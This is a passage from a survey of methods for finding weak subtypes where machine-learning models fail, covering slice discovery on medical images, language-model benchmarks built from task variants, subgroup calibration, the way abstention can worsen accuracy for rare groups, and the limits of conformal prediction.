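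The ranking of search methods depends on the test, so it is hard to say which is best. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced *SpotCheck*, which uses artificial images. The researchers control every feature of these images, so they know all of the model's blind spots. Wang and colleagues report results for three older methods on part of SpotCheck. Yu, Zou and colleagues tested the same three on Domino's planted subtypes in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025).

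| Method | Blind spots found on SpotCheck | Precision on Domino's rare subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 85% | 18% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 29% |
| Domino | 64% | 53% |

The order reverses completely. *Towards a More Rigorous Science* found that a method's success depends on how many blind spots a model has and how specific each one is. A developer with a real model doesn't know either in advance. A method can also find more blind spots by raising more false alarms. InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots on SpotCheck, but its false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's.

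Newer methods score higher on planted subtypes. Yu and colleagues' own method, which maximises error and coherence together, reached 61% precision on the rare ones. *CB-SLICE* (2026) recovers known biases well and labels its groups with keywords, but it works only on models built to predict named concepts before answering.

### Why a bad cluster may not mean a bad subtype

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw the right conclusion from the groups these programs return. They used a network that detects objects in everyday photographs and planted no errors in it. They chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20 groups of photographs, and another 20 groups were random samples of the network's misses.

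Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 groups, 20 photographs at a time, without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. For each group, they described a kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then searched for photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the network had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

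Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching photographs to test. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

Groups that looked more coherent were not more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The likely reason is that these programs select for errors. Suppose a network misses 30% of all trains, and also 30% of trains in snow. It would miss 60 of the trains in 200 snowy photographs, and a program could easily put 20 of those misses in one group. Anyone looking at that group would conclude that the network fails in snow, and would have to see the 140 snowy trains it detected to learn that snow makes no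 difference.

The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three people looked at each group, and they all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups and three different ones for 30%. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more often, but nobody in this study was an expert on the images. The study also provides little evidence about rare subtypes, because 44 hypotheses had too few matching photographs to be tested.

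Involving a person in the search can reduce the guesswork. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a weak subtype might be comments about a particular demographic group. Their program repeatedly selects errors, and a person labels whether they belong to the same pattern. For several subtypes, the program sorted the errors with competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the membership labels. But the dataset's creators had already defined these subtypes, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could find an unexpected one.

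### Groups that are weak by chance

A program that examines enough groups will find some that look weak by luck, and a real search may cover thousands. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one, because $1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) shows how misleading the results can be. The researchers searched tables of personal and financial data for groups of at least 20 people, defined by up to four recorded facts, on which a model had the lowest AUROC. In a census dataset of 199,523 people, the five worst groups averaged 25 members, and their AUROC averaged 0.95 below the overall figure. Only about one person in each group had the less common outcome, so the AUROC depended almost entirely on where the model ranked that person, and one bad ranking could look like total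 failure. When the researchers tested the five groups on separate data, only one was significantly worse than random groups of the same size and class balance. In the other four datasets they list, none of the top five was.

The full version of SubROC favours larger, more balanced groups and corrects for the number of tests. The five worst groups it found in the census data averaged 6,753 people, and all five passed the test on separate data. This finding is more believable but far less dramatic, since the groups' AUROC was only about 0.05 below the overall figure.

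When fewer than 2,500 cases were available for the search, the significance test eliminated almost every group. Medical test sets are often smaller than that, so a rare subtype could be eliminated even if the model does badly on it. The six abnormal-bone images among the 400 in the Adelaide audit would have had little chance of passing the significance test.

### Searches on medical images

Slice discovery has explained at least one medical puzzle. Earlier studies found that chest X-ray models diagnosed some conditions more accurately in one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. Anatomical differences did not seem to be the main reason. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) clustered X-rays by the features a pneumothorax model extracted from them, then compared the groups on which the model performed best and worst. The share of patients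 with chest drains differed between these groups, and the model was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

In a labelled sample from CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers balanced the share of drains between the sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. Drains therefore seem to account for much of the gap, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove they account for all of it. Comparing patients by recorded sex had revealed the problem but not its cause, so a warning based on sex would have directed doctors to the wrong feature.

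The same search suggested heart monitor wires as a new spurious correlate for atelectasis. Among X-rays without the condition, wires appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst group and 10% of a sample from the best. Among X-rays with it, wires appeared in 50% of the sample from the worst group and 99% of the sample from the best. The model apparently treated wires as a sign of disease. Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the balancing test for wires, so the role of wires in the gap between the sexes remains a hypothesis.

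A hospital might want to run such searches continually, as new patients arrive. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2025) adapted Domino for this by removing the correct diagnosis from its grouping step. The program can then group patients without a confirmed diagnosis, although measuring the diagnostic model's accuracy on each group still requires confirmed diagnoses. In a test with two planted artefacts, the program recovered the groups' true accuracies without being told about either artefact. When the task was detecting enlarged hearts on ordinary chest X-rays, it found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Dividing patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak.

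Their most striking result is a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer model was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms rather than missed cancers. The grouping step gave heavy weight to the model's predictions, so it may have collected lesions that the model called malignant. Where cancer is rare, most lesions in such a group will be false alarms. The model's mistakes are real, but the 5% figure is weak evidence of a distinct kind of lesion that a doctor could learn to recognise.

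*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a program that avoids unnamed groups by starting with named attributes. It is designed for hospitals whose records lack details such as the patient's age, the camera or the image quality. CAPRA estimates these from the image, corrects the estimates using a small set of cases with full records, and then measures errors for each attribute. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having records for only 2% to 5% of cases. CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure in 83% of cases, compared with 38% for groups based on image features alone. On chest X-rays, they agreed in 70.5% of cases, slightly less often than the simpler method's groups.

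CAPRA's estimates of how much performance differs between groups were also unreliable. For skin lesions, the gap was 11 percentage points with estimated attributes and 33 with the true records. For retinal photographs, it was 19 points with estimated attributes and 5 with the true records. Like a specialist's list of subtypes, CAPRA's list of attributes would have revealed the problem with chest drains only if someone had thought to include chest drains in it.

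### What a model's own features may leave out

Olesen and colleagues searched the features of the model they were testing, while Domino uses features from a different model. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that a model's own features may be the wrong ones to search. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't affect the diagnosis, such as sharpness or scanner noise. The network may still make more mistakes on unusually noisy images, but by its final layer it may have discarded the information that distinguishes them. If so, clustering the final layer's features won't group the noisy images together.

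Their alternative groups X-rays using the images themselves instead of the model's features. A Fourier transform splits each X-ray into patterns ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The program measures the average strength of the patterns at each scale and groups X-rays in which that strength changes similarly from scale to scale. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much.

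In the case they highlight, a model for detecting fluid around the lungs had an AUROC of 0.835 on one dataset overall but 0.645 on its worst group. No group defined by age, sex or direction of the X-ray beam scored below 0.824. However, the worst group was made by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images, so its members are unusual but not necessarily in the same way. Neither demographics nor visible differences readily explained the result. In two of the nine comparisons on data from other hospitals, this merged group did better than average. The method could help a hospital flag individual X-rays for checking, but it has not yet identified a subtype that anyone could describe to a doctor.

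Halimi and colleagues also didn't compare their groups with groups made by clustering the model's own features. Eyuboglu and colleagues had tested the general idea more directly, using photographs. They kept Domino's grouping step unchanged and found that embeddings from outside models gave nearly 15 percentage points more precision than the final features of the model under test. The difference was much smaller when the weakness came from a spurious correlate. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them somehow, which would explain why Olesen and colleagues could find them in its features. It has less need to represent a rare subtype separately from the common ones.

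A model that relies on drains contains information it could use to disclose the problem, but a model that represents a rare disease in the same way as a common one may be unable to disclose to a user that it fails on the rare disease. These experiments examined only the final layer, and earlier layers may preserve more information, so the results don't show that it is lost completely. An outside search can supply the missing distinction from another model, patient records or the raw image.

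The search program also has the correct answers. A model in use seldom receives feedback on which of its diagnoses were wrong, and a pattern of failure becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. But no search can find a weakness that is absent from its test cases. A hospital with no X-rays of Paget's disease could not find out how a model handles it, whichever features the program used.

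## Benchmarks that give language models many versions of one task

To test a language model, researchers can write as many versions of one task as they like and see which ones it gets wrong. They don't have to wait for a rare kind of case to turn up, as they would with hospital records.

### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers wanted to know whether any questions were so easy that a user could safely rely on the answers. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-3 and two early versions of GPT-4, on five tasks, each with its own measure of difficulty.

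| Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | The largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple choice, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transformations | Editing or reformatting a text, such as a conference schedule | Length of the text and size of the change |

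The researchers surveyed people recruited online about how hard they expected such questions to be and how well they did on them. They used the answers to choose the measures and convert them to a common scale, where a question's score is the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

In the study, researchers asked the models every question in 15 wordings and classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, excuses and text that didn't answer the question.

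Within a task, models were less accurate on questions people considered harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where a model would fail. But almost no questions were easy enough for a model to answer reliably. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the models in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

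Later models also avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. The loss mattered less because much of the early avoidance was stray text rather than an admission of ignorance, though stray text at least shows the user that something has gone wrong, unlike a plausible wrong answer. In most cases avoidance also did not rise in line with difficulty, so it would have been a poor form of abstention. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers had trained avoidance away by penalising answers that hedged.

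In a second survey, people judged whether the models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check. On the other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. Most participants were not experts, so the result is weak evidence of how well a chemist would check answers about chemistry.

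The study left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools such as a calculator, as the leading systems now do. Its error rates are therefore out of date.

### A score that requires every version to be right

Better evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It has 136 families of questions, each with one original and three variants that require the same skill but change such things as names, word order or the layout of a picture. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three answered it correctly. People usually needed about a minute.

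The usual score, called pass@1, is the share of attempts that are right. If a model gets $c$ of its six attempts at a question right, its pass@1 on that question is $c/6$. A stricter score, pass^4, is the probability that four attempts picked at random from the six are all right:

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A question's pass^4 is 1 if the model gets all six attempts right, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. The family pass^4 is the product of the values for its four questions. A model that gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six is correct on 23 of 24 attempts, or 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is 1/3.

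The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, higher than the 90.8% that individual people scored on the original questions. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, because one wrong answer in 16 fails a family. The stricter score matters most to someone building an automated process that has to work every time, while pass@1 is a better guide for someone with a single question.

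### Whether one failure predicts the next

Comparing the two scores also helps show how a model's failures are distributed. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of its attempts. If every attempt at every question had been equally likely to fail, the chance of getting all 16 right would have been $0.956^{16}$, or about 49%. The actual figure was 80.5%, so the failures must have been clustered.

The model's failures were concentrated mostly in single questions, and much less in families. Its average pass^4 on single questions was 93.8%. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family pass^4 would be $0.938^4$, or 77.4%. If the model always passed or failed all four together, it would be 93.8%. The actual family pass^4 was about a fifth of the way from 77.4% to 93.8%.

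Kelly and colleagues found similar results for all twelve of the best models. The correlation between failures within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that a model fails either all of a family's questions or none. In 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed any question, it failed only one of the four.

Different models, however, tended to fail the same question within a family. In 122 of the families, at least two of the 18 models failed at least one question, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for half or more of the failed attempts. In families where three or more models failed, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on questions at random.

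Something about particular questions, beyond bad luck, makes models from competing companies fail, but it usually isn't the skill that each question shares with the rest of its family. This makes a useful warning hard to write. A person would describe the weakness by the kind of question, such as working out which object is behind another, but for most families that description would cover three questions the model can answer and one it can't. Three correct answers are also weak evidence that the fourth will be correct. Checking with another company's model helps less than it would if the two models failed independently, although two models that are both wrong may at least give different answers.

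How the researchers chose questions limits how far this result generalises. They kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven got it wrong. This filter probably lowered the correlation within families. It removed questions that every model on the panel answered correctly, which made the remaining families more alike in difficulty. In an unfiltered sample, models would answer every question in many families correctly, so one failure might better predict others in the same family.

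The pattern also appears in models that weren't used for filtering. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and originals and variants were about equally hard for them. For all but six of 321 originals, the researchers also managed to write four variants that each caused at least one model to fail. So there were nearly always more failures close to a known one, though each may have come from a different model.

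### Which failures have a useful name

Some of the models' weaknesses in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy to name, above all visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share is partly explained by the fact that 58% of the questions included a picture, but it still implies that the models were at least about twice as likely to answer a picture question wrongly as a text-only one.

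A warning about pictures would help more with some models and settings than with others. Users can choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning helps far more with symbols than with pictures. The table gives the family pass^4 of two models at different settings.

| Model and reasoning effort | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 98.3% | 90.2% |
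| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 55.1% | 66.8% |

Both models' weaker area changes with the effort setting, from pictures at high effort to mathematical and symbolic tasks at low effort. A disclosure that "this model is unreliable on pictures" would mislead users of the low setting about where the model is weaker.

Users can't work out the weak areas from their own experience either. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest kinds for people and the hardest for models. This is consistent with the earlier finding that human difficulty predicts errors, because Zhou and colleagues compared easy and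 hard versions of the same task, not different kinds of task. The questions were also written to make models fail, which may explain some of the reversal.

Narrower descriptions also look promising. Objects that were partly hidden, overlapped or drawn over contributed to 16% of the failures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing a changed detail. A user could recognise either situation. But an AI judge identified these patterns by reading failed answers, and nobody counted how often models succeeded with partly hidden objects. The students who guessed at weak subtypes from groups of a network's errors went wrong because they also lacked information about its successes.

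Researchers can avoid this by defining the categories first and then measuring accuracy on everything in them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) did this by altering 100 grade-school maths problems. Some of the altered versions had no answer, for one of five reasons chosen in advance, and the right response was to point this out. Four models did so for 92% to 95% of the problems that lacked essential information. Three of the four (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) did so for only 7% to 8% of the problems with an impossible premise, and typically calculated a number instead.

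Averaged over all five reasons, the models scored between 55% and 73%, but these averages don't show how high or low the scores were for individual reasons. Stronger models did not reliably do better on impossible premises. The strongest, o4-mini, solved 98% of the unaltered problems but did no better on impossible premises than GPT-4o mini. The weakest, Microsoft's small phi4-mini, did best on them, at 47%. All four models are well behind today's leading systems, and another AI model graded the responses, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

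Language models do poorly on questions with impossible premises. This subtype is easy to name, but naming it is of limited use to someone about to ask a question, because anyone who has noticed that a premise is impossible doesn't need the warning. Golsefid's finding would help more as general advice to check the premises, because the model may not check them.

Other failures are spread more widely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of 500 questions about everyday constraints, such as safety conditions or the channel a message has to go through. At least one model failed on 211 of them. The failures occurred in nine of the ten types of constraint and in all ten question families with at least 12 members, so a warning that listed every affected type would cover almost the whole test. Failure rates varied by type, from 8 in 66 questions to 6 in 20, but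 these numbers are too small to show which types are really worse.

Models that fail on the same versions of a task may need different warnings. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that rewrites grade-school maths problems with new details, such as different numbers. Several small models did worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals. For phi-2, the gap disappeared when the model wrote code instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so its weakness was calculation. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers could find was that the models were repeating patterns learned in training. Users of phi-2 therefore need a warning to check its arithmetic, while users of the other two need a warning that the models may fail when the details of a familiar problem change.

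These tests support naming broad weak areas, and a few narrow ones where someone has guessed the right feature and measured it. They give much less evidence that most remaining failures belong to a subtype a user would recognise. For those failures, flagging individual answers would be more useful than a general description.

### Hedging in wrong answers

A model could provide such a flag by expressing doubt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, far more often than Google's or OpenAI's. A second AI judge gave lower rates for the same answers but the same order, with 26% for Anthropic, 10% for Google and 6% for OpenAI. Outright refusal to commit was rare, at 4% of wrong answers.

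To interpret these rates, readers also need to know how often a model hedges when it is right. Suppose a model gets 930 of 1,000 questions right and hedges on 39% of the 70 it gets wrong, or about 27. If it also hedges on 5% of its right answers, or about 47, more than a third of its hedged answers are wrong, and a user would do well to check them. If it hedges on 39% of its right answers too, or about 363, only 7% of its hedged answers are wrong, the same as for its answers in general.

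The higher rate for Anthropic's models may reflect better awareness of error or just a more cautious style. The exam's data include labels only for the wrong answers, so they fit either explanation. Experiments in which models forecast their own success can separate the two.

### Unevenness between similar games

*Humanity's First Exam* started with questions that models got wrong and examined similar ones. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measures unevenness by generating tests without regard to what any model gets wrong. Its program invents two-player betting card games, loosely like poker, with new rules each time. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck, may risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card between betting rounds, and loses three points for each king at the end. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised how to play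 them.

The researchers chose 50 games that differed as much as possible and had 12 language models play more than 40,000 matches against each other. They described each game by five properties, such as the number of situations a player can face and how much the best move depends on what happens later in the deal. They calculated these properties by simulation, without using the models' results.

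Their measure of *local jaggedness* shows how much a model's strength differs between games with similar properties. For each model, they predict its strength on one game from a smooth trend through the other 49 and record the prediction error. They repeat this for every game, take the standard deviation of the errors, and remove the part that chance would produce. The unit is how much a game's payoff varies under random play, so that games with different stakes are comparable.

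Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest player and the most uneven, at 0.35. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 came next at 0.17, and the leading models of spring 2026 were between 0.08 and 0.12. The values for three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, are less precise because those models faced only one opponent in most of the games.

In a related calculation, Shadarevian and colleagues compared how much models' strengths varied from game to game with how much the models differed overall. About half of the apparent variation between games was noise. Without a correction for this noise, a benchmark with few trials per case can make a model look far more jagged than it is.

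By this measure, strong models perform fairly evenly across games. But the smooth trend across the five properties explained only about a third of the variation between games for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rest might follow a property that nobody measured. The most informative of the five was how much the best move depends on later play, which the researchers estimate by simulating thousands of continuations. A property can therefore predict where a model will do badly even if a player couldn't see it in the rules.

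A low jaggedness score also doesn't rule out isolated failures like those in *Humanity's First Exam*. A model's strength on a game is an average over many deals, so it could hide a type of hand that the model always plays badly.

Finding every failure requires a task small enough to test completely. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) presents one for networks of about 40,000 parameters, far smaller than any language model. Each board in the task is low, middle or high depending on its total, and the network must use the categories of the current and earlier boards to predict the next one. On ordinary sequences, the average gap between the predicted and true probabilities was less than a thirtieth of the limit for passing.

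There were 24,435 possible boards, few enough to check them all. In a later round of training, three networks misread 58, 328 and 87 of them. Of these, 57, 289 and 87 had totals in a narrow band around the two cutoffs between categories, although that band contained under 4% of all boards. The rest had totals just below the band. Boards near the cutoffs were uncommon in training, but adding more did not reliably solve the problem.

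This is a weak subtype with an exact description, "totals close to a cutoff", and it suggests one reason a model might fail a single question in a family. Boards with totals of 12 and 13 look almost identical but belong to different categories, so a network that places the cutoff slightly wrong will misread one and not the other. Tsiokos leaves open whether anything similar happens in larger systems. It would be much harder to detect there, because nobody can list every question a user might ask or say in advance where the cutoffs lie.

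## What mathematics says about confidence and abstention on weak subtypes

When nobody can say what a set of failures has in common, a warning has to rely on the model's confidence in each answer. Good overall calibration is not enough, because underconfidence on some cases can cancel out overconfidence on others. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. It gets 95% of 900 common cases right, but only 45% of 100 cases from a weak subtype. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 right answers, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy, even though its answers on the weak subtype are more likely to be wrong than right.

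Calibration within subgroups is stricter. It requires confidence to match accuracy in each group $g$, at every confidence level $v$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\ \text{group} = g) = v$$

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a program that estimates how likely each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, is to be right. They had already corrected its estimates topic by topic. Among computer-security answers that it rated 70% to 80% likely to be right, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the estimates looked accurate. But when the reasoning the model wrote before answering considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the average estimate was about 76% for both groups. These percentages imply that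 the less reliable group made up about two fifths of the answers, so an average can hide even a large group of unreliable answers.

Language can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Meta's LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English, so a mostly English test would give users of other languages a false impression of its calibration.

### How abstention can make the worst group worse

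*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that abstention, also called selective classification, can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on a weak subtype.

Their analysis uses the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. They rescale confidence so that 0 means the model is undecided between two answers. On this scale, a right answer at 90% confidence has a margin of about 1.1, and a wrong one has a margin of about −1.1. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least $\tau$, its accuracy on the cases it answers is

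$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau) + P(\text{margin} \le -\tau)}$$

*Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and plotting accuracy against coverage gives the *accuracy-coverage curve*. Each group has its own curve, even though the same threshold applies to all groups.

Take a system with 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and suppose it then keeps only its confident answers.

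| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases, all answers | 855 | 45 | 95.0% |
| Rare cases, all answers | 60 | 40 | 60.0% |
| Total, all answers | 915 | 85 | 91.5% |
| Common cases, confident answers | 800 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Rare cases, confident answers | 30 | 30 | 50.0% |
| Total, confident answers | 830 | 35 | 96.0% |

When the system can abstain, overall accuracy rises from 91.5% to 96.0%, but accuracy on rare cases falls from 60% to 50%. On rare cases, it withholds half of its right answers and only a quarter of its wrong ones, so its confidence is a misleading guide to which answers are right. It may still appear more cautious on these cases, since it abstains on 40% of them and only 11% of the common ones.

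Abstention still helps somewhat here, because it reduces wrong answers on rare cases from 40 to 30. If a competent person handles every case the system passes on, the rare group as a whole may be better off. The people harmed are those who receive an answer and trust it more because the system hasn't abstained. Rare cases also make up a larger share of the remaining errors, 30 of 35 compared with 40 of 85 before abstention.

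Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which models were known to rely on a spurious correlate. They grouped the examples by correct label and correlate, which gave groups such as "fluid around the lung, no support device".

| Dataset | Task | Spurious correlate | Worst group's accuracy as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
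| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Abstention improved overall accuracy on all five datasets. Even on MultiNLI, where it helped the worst group, it helped other groups more. When the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

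In CheXpert-device, results tended to be worst for patients with fluid but no support device, who may not have been diagnosed or treated. The researchers had selected the training X-rays so that 90% showed either both fluid and a device or neither. This correlation is stronger than in the original collection, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary hospital data.

Jones and colleagues also calculated what would happen if abstention treated the groups alike, to separate the effect of abstention from the gap that already existed. This comparison keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but draws them proportionally from each group. In the worked example, the system keeps 91% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. At these rates, the rare cases would have about 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones left, an accuracy of 77% instead of 50%. On all five datasets,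 the real models did substantially worse on the worst group than they would have under this comparison.

### When abstention helps and when it hurts

Raising the confidence threshold removes answers with margins near zero. The remaining answers are confidently right or confidently wrong, so their accuracy depends on how quickly each kind becomes rarer as confidence rises.

Jones and colleagues proved that, for margins with a symmetric distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model is right at least half the time before abstaining, and never increases it if the model is right less often. The proof also requires left-log-concavity, which limits the shape of the distribution below its mean and which the bell curve satisfies.

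For example, suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is also 1. Counting only confident answers, accuracy rises from 95% to 99.5% in one group and from 60% to 68% in another, but falls from 40% to 32% in a third.

This theorem can't explain the rare cases in the table, which started at 60% accuracy and got worse. Their margins must break at least one of its two conditions, for instance by being asymmetric, with too many confident errors. Something similar happened in the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Their accuracy was above 50% before any abstention, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, and their accuracy rose and then fell. Jones and colleagues left open exactly which distributions produce this pattern.

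The remedy they tested was to reduce the gap between groups before adding abstention. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(\theta) \mid g]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. Models trained this way had more similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then consistently improved accuracy on the worst group. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device compared with abstention that treats groups alike.

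Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not for the cases the model handles in use, so someone must already have found and labelled the weak subtype. The experiments used image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, and took confidence from the models' output probabilities or from variation between repeated runs. They don't establish how often the same problem affects confidence that a current chatbot states in words.

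### Why no method can guarantee every case

Developers can use *conformal prediction* to get a guarantee for a system as a whole, instead of hoping that its confidence is reliable. The method replaces a single answer with a range or set of possible answers that should contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

In the simplest version, for numerical predictions, the developer sets aside some cases with known answers, runs the trained model on them and records the size of each error. The range for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus roughly the error that 95% of the held-out cases stayed within. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out cases, the range contains the truth at least 95% of the time. This is true for any model, although a poor one will have wide ranges. The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the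 cases carries no information. It does not hold at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the held-out cases.

The 95% is another average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right for enough older patients.

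*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proved that no useful method can provide the stronger guarantee of 95% for each individual case without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, the range would have to be infinitely long. For a choice between labels, Vovk showed that each label must appear in the reported set with at least the promised probability. With two labels and a 95% guarantee, the set would contain at least 1.9 labels on average, so the program would nearly always report "ill or healthy".

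The reason is that the data never contain the exact same case twice. A particular X-ray, and a tiny region of almost identical ones, could follow a different rule from all the others. A training set would almost certainly contain no examples from that region, so it would look the same whether or not the exception existed. A method guaranteed to be right whatever rules the data follow must therefore allow for every possible answer, including the exceptional one.

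This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the method must work for every possible distribution of data. If similar cases have similar answers, a method can learn from a case's neighbours, and Lei and Wasserman built one that approaches the individual guarantee as the data grow. The second is that no exact case has a positive probability of recurring. This holds for continuous measurements but not strictly for text, since people repeat short questions. Long prompts seldom recur, however, so the practical difficulty remains.

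One could instead ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, whatever defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone 99.5% ranges, which may be far wider. These ranges miss the truth for only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of patients, that tenth has a miss rate of 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, because "every group" includes collections of patients with nothing in common.

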